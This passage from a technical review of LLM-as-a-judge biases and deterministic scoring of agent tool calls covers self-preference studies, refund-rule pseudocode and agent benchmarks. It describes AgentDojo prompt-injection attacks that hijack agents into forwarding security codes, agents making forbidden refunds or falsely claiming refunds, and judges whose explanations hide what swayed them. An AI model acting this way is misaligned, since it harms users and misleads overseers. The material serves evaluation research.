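| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |

Many of the MT-Bench changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Only the combined method's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant under both of the paper's statistical tests after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0%, the highest agreement in the study, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost per comparison.

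The position swap helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar largely because the benchmarks handle ties differently. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so recording a flipped verdict as a tie is sometimes correct. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so any tie counts as an error. Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy that did not lower agreement on either benchmark.

The combined method increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, even the two whose agreement rose most. GPT-4o's score went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.40 to +0.32. The rubric's criteria may contribute to the increase, because filler can look like completeness or depth. But step-by-step reasoning alone raised the same four scores, so the rubric can't be the whole cause.

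Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. With the combined method, both scores were above 0.70. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which removes the cue instead of relying on the judge to ignore it.

### Why the measurements disagree

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no verbosity bias. They measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They suggest that the bias has shrunk substantially over the past two generations of models, but caution that they tested only one pairwise rubric.

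Newer models can't explain the gap between the two studies, because all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21 in the other study. Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of 0.001 in one study and a bias score of +0.44 in the other. Capability seems to matter when the test stays the same. Yang and colleagues added the same padding string to answers in LLMBar, and their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

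The prompt probably explains part of the gap. In Soumik's experiment, changing the prompt and procedure moved GPT-4o's score by 0.32. However, the scores reported for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at least +0.32 under every method.

The definition of bias most likely explains the rest. Ordinary pairs often differ in quality, which can decide the verdict before length has any influence. In the expansion pairs the content is nearly the same, so a judge that uses length to decide close calls will show a large effect. No one has yet tested this directly by applying both measures to the same judges with the same prompt.

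The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce values of about 0.01 to 0.02 even if the true correlation were zero, and most of the 21 are below 0.005. People often prefer longer answers too, so one might expect some correlation from judges that agree with people about 80% of the time. One possible cause is that the calculation swapped the verdicts but not the length differences when combining the results, which would make the two orders cancel out even for a judge with a strong preference for length. The figure is therefore weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared.

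Judges that also read images seem more vulnerable to padding. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, added filler by hand to 200 answers and had five such judges choose between the original and the padded version, in both orders. Some strongly favoured the padded answers, and the researchers concluded that verbosity was a bigger problem than the order of the answers.

That comparison uses two different scales. A judge passes the position test if it picks the same answer in both orders, and it passes the verbosity test if it picks the shorter answer. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score perfectly on position and zero on verbosity. The prompt also required a choice, so a judge with no preference would fail the verbosity test about half the time. Soumik's judges, by contrast, could call a tie.

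The main experiments in *MM-JudgeBias* suggest why presentation might influence these judges more. The researchers replaced images with a black rectangle, which should have made most answers impossible to verify, but the judges lowered their scores by an average of only 29% of the maximum possible amount. When the researchers also removed the question, the average drop rose to 55%. A judge that doesn't check an answer against the image has to rely mostly on the text, although the study did not test whether this causes the preference for length.

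### Tone, source and date

Soumik's formatting pairs do not cover tone, and confidence is harder to isolate than layout. Deleting "may" from a sentence makes it sound more confident but also strengthens the claim. If the stronger claim is unsupported, a judge that lowers the score is grading correctly, as in the overclaiming experiment by Chen and colleagues. A cleaner test would add a remark that carries no evidence, such as "I am certain of this analysis", and leave every claim unchanged.

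Labels about an answer's source or date are easier to control than its length or style. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented labels to 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They swapped the labels without changing the texts or their order. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to choose the better text and briefly explain why.

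On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16 points. On the stories, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Source labels had a similar effect. Swapping "human expert" and "unknown source" changed GPT-4o's choices on ELI5 by 18 points. On the stories, swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22 towards the text labelled "human".

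It is sometimes reasonable for a judge to use a label. An explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 may well be out of date, and the judges could not detect that the dates were invented. A date is a much weaker reason to grade a short story differently. In either case, a reader of the verdict would want to know that the label influenced it, but none of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels, citing qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, which left little room to list every influence.

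A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found some exceptions. It tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. With date labels on ELI5, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but swapping the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Evaluators therefore can't detect this bias by reading a judge's explanations. They have to swap the labels and compare the verdicts, or remove the labels before judging.

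### When style is part of quality

Style is arguably part of quality. Headings help a reader find the right step in a long set of instructions, and a fuller explanation can prevent a follow-up question. AlpacaEval at first left length uncontrolled because people had also shown a preference for longer answers. When the aim is to predict which answer readers will like, a judge is biased only to the extent that its preferences differ from theirs. By that measure, GPT-4o's preference for markdown in Soumik's sample was close to correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was far too strong.

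The objection fails when the question is which action an agent took. The shop agent's $400 refund for a $40 kettle is wrong whether the agent explains it in one line or in five paragraphs with bullet points. To test a judge, an evaluator can keep the tool calls and the end state fixed, rewrite only the agent's closing message, and have the judge classify the action again. If the label changes more often than it does when the evaluator repeats the original prompt, the writing is affecting the judge's classification. When the message is itself the action, such as an email that discloses a customer's address, the rewrite must preserve what the message discloses.

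## How models grade their own output

A judge's taste in style can also favour a particular author, most obviously when the judge wrote one of the answers itself. Since Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility of self-preference, later studies have made three different claims under that name, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A judge scores its own output higher than other models' output | The judge's scores for both |
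| It does so by more than quality warrants | An independent measure of quality, or other judges' scores for the same answers |
| It does so because it recognises its own output | An experiment that changes recognition, or the judge's belief about who wrote the text, without changing quality |

### Raw gaps and quality

The simplest measure is the raw gap:

raw gap = P(judge chooses its own answer) − P(judge chooses the other answer)

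A fair judge that writes good answers will have a large raw gap. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore took human preferences into account. They adapted equal opportunity, a fairness standard for classifiers:

bias = P(judge chooses its own, given that people prefer it) − P(judge chooses the other, given that people prefer that one)

The result is zero if the judge agrees with people equally often in both cases.

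Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 200 questions, and people have identified the better answer in each pair:

| | Judge chose its own | Judge chose the other | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own answer better | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Other answer better | 12 | 68 | 80 |

The judge chose its own answer in 60% of pairs and the other model's in 40%, a raw gap of 20 points. But its own answer was also more often the better one. The judge chose the better answer in 90% of the pairs where its own was better and 85% of the pairs where the other model's was better. The equal-opportunity gap, the difference between those two rates, is only 5 points.

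Even those 5 points may not be favouritism, because the judge made 12 errors in each direction, and 12 is 15% of 80 but 10% of 120. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines overall bias as the share of verdicts for the judge's own answers minus the share of pairs in which those answers are better. Here that is 60% − 60% = 0.

The difference between these measures matters for the best-known result. Wataoka and colleagues tested eight chatbots from 2023 on conversations with human votes. GPT-4 had the largest equal-opportunity gap, 0.520 (0.945 − 0.425), and its raw gap was 0.749. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs used to calculate the 0.520, and GPT-4 chose it in 2,012, only 2 percentage points more often. GPT-4 and the human voters disagreed on 268 pairs. If GPT-4 had chosen its own answer in exactly half of those,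 the equal-opportunity gap would still have been 0.41. Most of the 0.520 therefore reflects how rarely people preferred the other model's answer.

### Self-preference when answers can be checked

Answers to mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions can be checked without relying on anyone's taste. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems also judged more accurately and chose their own answers more often. When exactly one answer to a MATH500 problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 97% of the time.

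When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

A model that gets a problem wrong may simply repeat the mistake when it grades. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the correct alternative unchanged:

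excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Llama 3.3 70B still favored itself, choosing its own wrong answers on MMLU 65% of the time, 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The findings were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently reduce the excess and sometimes increased it.

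*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) examined a related task, in which four models could accept or reject machine-verified corrections to their own drafts. The models showed little or no sign of being more reluctant to accept corrections because the drafts were their own.

### Different judges, same answer

Open-ended questions have no answer key, but an evaluator can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without names. The measure is

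rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This bias was positive for all eight models, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also tended to rank that answer first.

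On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict grader would produce this pattern, because strictness lowers every score without changing the ranking.

The study had not completed its blinded physician review, so it can't show whether a model or its seven peers ranked an answer more accurately. A model with unusual criteria for a good answer would write answers that meet those criteria and favor such answers when grading, even without information about which model wrote each one.

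### Twenty judges on answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. Two models outside that group, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points, and each model judged such pairs in both orders. Their measure is

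β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is how often the judge chose its own answer in both orders. For the baseline, ρ₀, the researchers took equal-quality pairs written by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. The last column of the table is a competence check, the share of correct choices between answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

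| Judge | Own answer chosen (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Bias (β) | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | +0.181 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 | 85% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.499 | 0.399 | +0.100 | 85% |
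| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.510 | 0.415 | +0.095 | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.504 | 0.415 | +0.090 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 | 85% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.030 | 0.082 | −0.052 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 | 55% |
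| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 51% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Accurate judges could still be strongly biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest accuracy on easy pairs and the strongest self-preference, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as accurate and had the strongest bias against its own answers.

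Some of the figures are doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking are capable reasoning models but performed close to chance on the easy pairs, perhaps because the prompt required a single-letter reply. The breakdown by task type is also inconsistent. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's bias on text generation is given as 0.86 in one place and 0.336 in another.

The control for quality is also approximate. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the 0.25-point threshold, so some pairs labeled equal probably weren't. Three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. The main conclusions held for thresholds from 0 to 0.75.

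Subtracting ρ₀ can't fully remove a judge's general preferences for style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it removes these too. Each pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target once, so a preference for headings raises one result and lowers the other. When the judge's own answers have more headings than most, that preference still appears as self-preference.

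To reduce the bias, the researchers had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. They tested this on the four judges with the highest β. It reduced bias by 31.5% on average, and accuracy on easy pairs stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The reduction for the other three must have averaged only 10–19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

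### The dictionary-definition study

In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four language models judged 8,000 blind comparisons of definitions from the models themselves and from five established English dictionaries. One model's self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points, the largest recent figure. The judges also chose the first definition 65.7% of the time.

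Blinding removes the influence of names but doesn't control for quality. A model may write clearer definitions than a dictionary's, and a fair judge would then prefer them. The abstract describes no independent rating of the definitions, so it's unclear how much of the 73.3-point gap is unwarranted. Length probably doesn't explain the gap, because the models' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries'.

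### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Fine-tuning models on various tasks changed how well they could identify their own summaries of news articles, and self-preference rose linearly with this ability. They called their evidence initial, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

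The control used by Roytburg and colleagues weakens the case. When they repeated the summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18–23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. They did not re-test the fine-tuned models, which provide more direct evidence of a causal link.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity instead, which they measured with perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it. For a text of N tokens,

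perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of one quarter, it is 4. A model usually finds its own writing predictable, so its perplexity on that text is low.

Most of the judges the researchers analysed favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not the judge had written them. This suggests that a judge can favour its own answers without knowing it wrote them. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge in the study.

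*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to model families. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four, and no judge graded its own output. Each family's answers received 3.4–8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges. When judges were compared on the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A raw comparison would have put it at 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were stronger.

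Perplexity was about 2 for text from the judge's own model family and 4 for text from other families. Adding familiarity to a regression reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution against reading this as the share of the effect that familiarity causes, since something else could make a text both more predictable to a judge and more likely to receive a high score from it.

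Current models are poor at recognizing their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to identify which of them had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance. But a model can respond differently to its own text even if it cannot name the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's predictions are less uncertain when it reads its own text than when it reads another model's.

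*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models for self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then graded all the sets on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than the other sets. After the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets, the difference was 0.003 points. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set half the time, against 10% by chance. This fits the idea that self-preference depends on wording.

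The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, regardless of their actual source. Labels of authorship can therefore change a judge's grade, but this does not show that judges infer authorship from the text alone.

### What the remedies can and cannot remove

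Hiding authorship removes the effect of labels but not any effect of the wording. When Ansari and colleagues showed which model wrote each answer, rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the names had not been reducing self-preference. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but they told the judge outright that the work was its own, whereas a model shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect it with itself. Evaluators should still remove both kinds of label, along with any sentence in which a model identifies itself.

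Written criteria don't remove the bias either. In the medical study, it averaged 1.26 places without a rubric and 1.22 with one.

Using a judge from another family, such as a Gemini judge to compare a Claude agent with a GPT agent, removes the most direct link between the judge and the models it grades. Sharing a family does not always inflate scores, and a check for ToolFailBench, a benchmark of tool-use failures, found no inflation. A judge from a third family may still favour one side, because developers sometimes train a model on text generated by another company's model, which can pass on that model's style and standards for a good answer.

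A panel of judges from different model families can balance preferences that a single judge would impose. If four families each supply one judge and one candidate, every candidate has one judge in four from its own family. With the effects that Awuni and colleagues measured, that judge adds about 2.1 points to the average support for the most favoured family and 0.9 points for the least favoured, so most of the advantage cancels out. When a panel included a judge related to only one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel.

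Panels do little about errors that their members share. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and choosing judges from different families or changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. A panel drawn from several families can therefore offset each member's preference for its own output and still agree on the wrong answer, for example because every member likes the same formatting. To detect that, an evaluator needs human labels or checkable answers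 for at least a sample of the cases.

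## How a deterministic scorer turns a tool call into a label

Unlike an LLM judge, a deterministic scorer can classify an agent's actions from the log of its tool calls alone, so rewriting the agent's message can't change the label. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are permitted and write those rules as code.

Suppose a shop gives its support agent three rules. It must look up an order before refunding it, it must never refund more than the order total, and it needs approval for any refund above $200. A customer asks for a refund on order A17, which cost $42, and an evaluator runs the agent four times:

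1. The agent looks up the order and refunds $42.
2. The agent looks up the order, refunds $4,200 and writes an excellent message.
3. The agent calls no tool but tells the customer that the refund is on its way.
4. The agent looks up the order, then sends a refund request with its closing bracket missing. The request is not valid JSON, the text format that most tool calls use.

For each run, the software around the agent records every tool call and its result, in order. The log has to come from the tools because the agent's own account may be false, as in the third run. The scorer then parses each call into a tool name and arguments.

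Next the scorer normalises the arguments, so that "a17" and "#A17" count as the same order and two spellings of a file path count as the same file. Units need the most care. An amount of 4200 means $42 if the refund tool takes cents and $4,200 if it takes dollars, so the scorer should read the unit from the tool's definition and never guess it from the number.

The scorer then applies its predicates, which are functions that inspect a call, a trajectory or an end state and return true or false. If a run contains several findings, the scorer chooses the label by a fixed order of precedence. It returns the label with the evidence for it, and the evaluator counts the labels over many runs.

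In this pseudocode, `orders` holds the shop's own record of each order before the run, so the scorer doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote:

```
def score_run(log, orders):
    findings, looked_up, approved = [], set(), {}

    for event in log:                        # in time order
        call = parse(event)
        if call is None:
            findings.append(("unparseable", event.id, ["invalid JSON"]))
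            continue
        call = normalise(call)               # names, order IDs, dollars

        if call.tool == "lookup_order" and event.succeeded:
            looked_up.add(call.order)
        if call.tool == "request_approval" and event.granted:
            approved[call.order] = call.amount
        if call.tool == "refund":
            broken = []
            if call.order not in looked_up:
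                broken.append("no lookup")
            if call.amount > orders[call.order].total:
                broken.append("above order total")
            if call.amount > 200 and approved.get(call.order, 0) < call.amount:
                broken.append("no approval")
            label = "forbidden" if broken else "permitted"
            findings.append((label, event.id, broken))

    for label in ["forbidden", "unparseable", "permitted"]:
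        evidence = [f for f in findings if f[0] == label]
        if evidence:
            return label, evidence
    return "no action", []
```

| Run | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $42 refund | permitted | Call 2: no rule broken |
| $4,200 refund, excellent message | forbidden | Call 2: above order total, no approval |
| No tool call | no action | No refund call in the log |
| Malformed refund call | unparseable | Call 2: invalid JSON |

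The last loop sets the precedence of the labels. One forbidden refund outweighs any number of permitted ones, which is what the shop would want. "Unparseable" also outranks "permitted", so an agent that sends a malformed call, reads the error and then refunds the correct amount is labelled "unparseable". An evaluator who cares only about the outcome would put "permitted" higher. Either order is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

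The evaluator also has to choose which runs to include in the denominator when aggregating the labels. The one forbidden run is 25% of all four runs, 33% of the three readable ones, and 50% of the two that contain a readable refund call, so the evaluator should publish the count for each label.

The refund rules mix several kinds of predicate. Benchmarks for agents use four main families of check, and they would sort these runs differently.

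### Matching calls to a reference

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. It compares each call with a reference call using their abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its spacing and punctuation. The checker compares the function name and the names, types and values of the arguments. Because the tools don't have to run, the method extends easily to thousands of functions.

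In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test for another evaluation framework, a user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. If a request needs several calls, the model gets credit only when all of them match, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains.

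A matcher can report exactly which argument was wrong, but it may reject a call that would have done the same thing as the expected one. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) found that BFCL's checker rejected a book search because its two keywords were in a different order. The checker also rejected a call that left out a page number, even though the expected page was the documented default.

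The repaired checker ignores the order of such lists and reads default values from the tool's description. For strings of several words, it also accepts a paraphrase if a small language model's numerical representations of the two texts are similar enough. A threshold loose enough to accept harmless rewording may also accept a real difference.

A mismatch doesn't show that the agent did anything forbidden. If the reference is a $42 refund, refunds of $4,200 and $41.99 both fail, though only the first breaks the shop's rules.

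Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* is now in its fourth version, V4, and its software package page lists a release dated March 23, 2026. V4 added web search, memory and format sensitivity. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, the search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn tasks 30%, and single-turn calls, the benchmark's original subject, 20%.

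The remaining 10% covers the formula's "hallucination" category. According to Stanford AIMS's *BFCL*, BFCL includes requests that none of the available functions can satisfy. The correct label for these requests is "no action".

### Comparing end states

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for reading and changing a database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score each run as

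reward = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Both are otherwise 0. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much money two options would save. The agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear in its messages.

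This method gives the agent freedom in how it talks and what it looks up, but it needs tasks with only one correct outcome. The researchers read trial runs and revised each customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with zero or low success rates, since a task the agent never passes may have a faulty reference answer.

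An end-state check doesn't test how the agent reached that state. A $42 refund issued without a lookup leaves the same database as the correct run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn full reward after issuing a return without the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they leave other rules, such as baggage allowances, to the agent.

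The method can also reward inaction. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited the successor, τ²-Bench, which adds checks on the agent's actions and messages. In one task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed the task because the database had not changed and no other check required the return.

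### Testing for forbidden effects

Some checks test only for a specific harm. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with hidden instructions. It has a utility function for each user task, which returns true if the agent completed the task, and a security function for each attack, which returns true if the agent met the attacker's goal. One attack asks the agent to forward a Facebook security code to an outside address. Both functions receive the agent's output and the state of the environment before and after the run, so they can distinguish an email the agent sent from one that was already there.

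The researchers decided against an LLM judge because instructions that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. A function that checks the sent mail for a particular recipient can't be hijacked this way.

The security function checks only whether the agent carried out the attacker's specific goal. If the hidden instructions cause the agent to delete the user's files instead of forwarding the code, the function still returns false. It also returns false for an agent that does nothing or fails at everything. Command R+, a 2024 model, carried out the attacker's goal in 1% of cases, but it completed only 25% of user tasks even without an attack. GPT-4o's figures were 48% and 69%. AgentDojo reports both measures, so readers can identify such cases. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 measured only unsafe behaviour, so they could not distinguish a careful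 agent from an idle one.

The first version of AgentDojo combined 97 user tasks with attacks to make 629 security cases. By June 2026 it had over 900 such combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

### Checking order and prerequisites

The shop's lookup and approval rules depend on what happened before the refund, so the scorer needs the whole trajectory. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) applies rules of this kind to agents that use business websites. Each task has policies attached, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. The current version has 375 tasks and 3,057 policies.

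One of its functions tests whether a given sequence of actions occurs in the trajectory, either back to back or with other steps in between. Others count how often an action occurs or compare the page address with a list. When policies conflict, the organisation's rules take priority, followed by the user's preferences and then the task instructions. For example, if company policy requires new code repositories to be private, an agent should keep them private even if the user asks for a public one.

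Levy and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. A scorer that checked only completion would also have passed the 9.3% of tasks that the agents completed while breaking a policy.

A sequence rule can be too loose if it ignores arguments. The rule "a lookup, then a refund" would accept a lookup of someone else's order, which is why the pseudocode stores order numbers. Rules about consent are harder to check because the agent asks for permission in its own words. ST-WebAgentBench compares the agent's message with a template by string similarity, so it could miss a clear question that is worded unexpectedly. The simulated user also approves every request, so the benchmark can test whether an agent asks but not whether it would respect a refusal.

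The table applies each family to the four refund runs and two more. Here, we assume that the reference lists only the $42 refund and that the database stores only the total refunded. The forbidden effect is a total refund above the order's price.

| Run on the $42 order | Reference call | End state | Forbidden effect | Lookup and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, then $42 refund | match | match | clear | clear |
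| Lookup, then $4,200 refund | mismatch | mismatch | violation | violation |
| No tool call | mismatch | mismatch | clear | clear |
| Lookup, then malformed refund | mismatch | mismatch | clear | clear |
| $42 refund without a lookup | match | match | clear | violation |
| Lookup, then two $21 refunds | mismatch | match | clear | clear |

Only the parsing step distinguishes the run without a tool call from the run with a malformed one; none of the four columns records the difference.

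### Choices that change the label

Suppose the payment system had rejected the $4,200 refund. The shop would have lost nothing, but the agent would still have tried to pay out a hundred times the price of the order. A scorer that counts attempts would label the run "forbidden", while one that counts completed actions would label it "no action". The simplest solution is to record both, since attempts are better evidence of how the agent would behave with weaker safeguards, and completed actions are better evidence of the damage it did.

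The pseudocode counts any attempted refund, but it counts a lookup only if it succeeds, because a failed lookup gives the agent no information about the order. Strands Agents' *Deterministic evaluators*, which documents a set of ready-made checks, describes a similar rule for skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load. A refused load doesn't count as using the skill, but the recorded reason shows whether the agent tried to load it and failed or never tried.

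Penalising every failed attempt would also punish agents that correct their mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on multi-turn BFCL tasks and found that, depending on the model, 12% to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call.

An agent can also produce the same effect with different tools. If the shop's agent can issue store credit or send a bank transfer, a rule about the tool named "refund" will miss a $4,200 payment made either way. Checking the total value that left the shop would catch refunds, credits and transfers, provided the log covers every account. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator has to list every tool that can produce the effect.

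A scorer also needs a policy for different routes to a correct result. *Forethought* (2026) describes a human review of runs that BFCL V4 had marked as failures. The reviewers overturned a failure only if the agent had reached the same state by another valid path, differed only in formatting, or done preparatory steps that the reference left out. They still counted an unrequested action with real side effects as an error, even if the final result looked similar to the user.

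The evaluator must also choose between one label and several. The $4,200 refund broke two rules, but the label "forbidden" doesn't show that unless the evidence is kept with it. ST-WebAgentBench's main score, Completion under Policy, gives credit only if the agent finishes the task with no violations, so a task with one violation scores the same as a task with ten. By that score, the agent AgentWorkflowMemory (20%) did better than WorkArena-Legacy (15%), but it acted without the required consent 37 times, compared with four for WorkArena-Legacy. A company worried about deleted records might prefer WorkArena-Legacy, which is why the benchmark also reports violations by type.

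Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend three separate results for each run: whether the tool calls were correct, whether the agent completed the task, and whether a check of the outcome confirms it.

### Why a parse failure needs its own label

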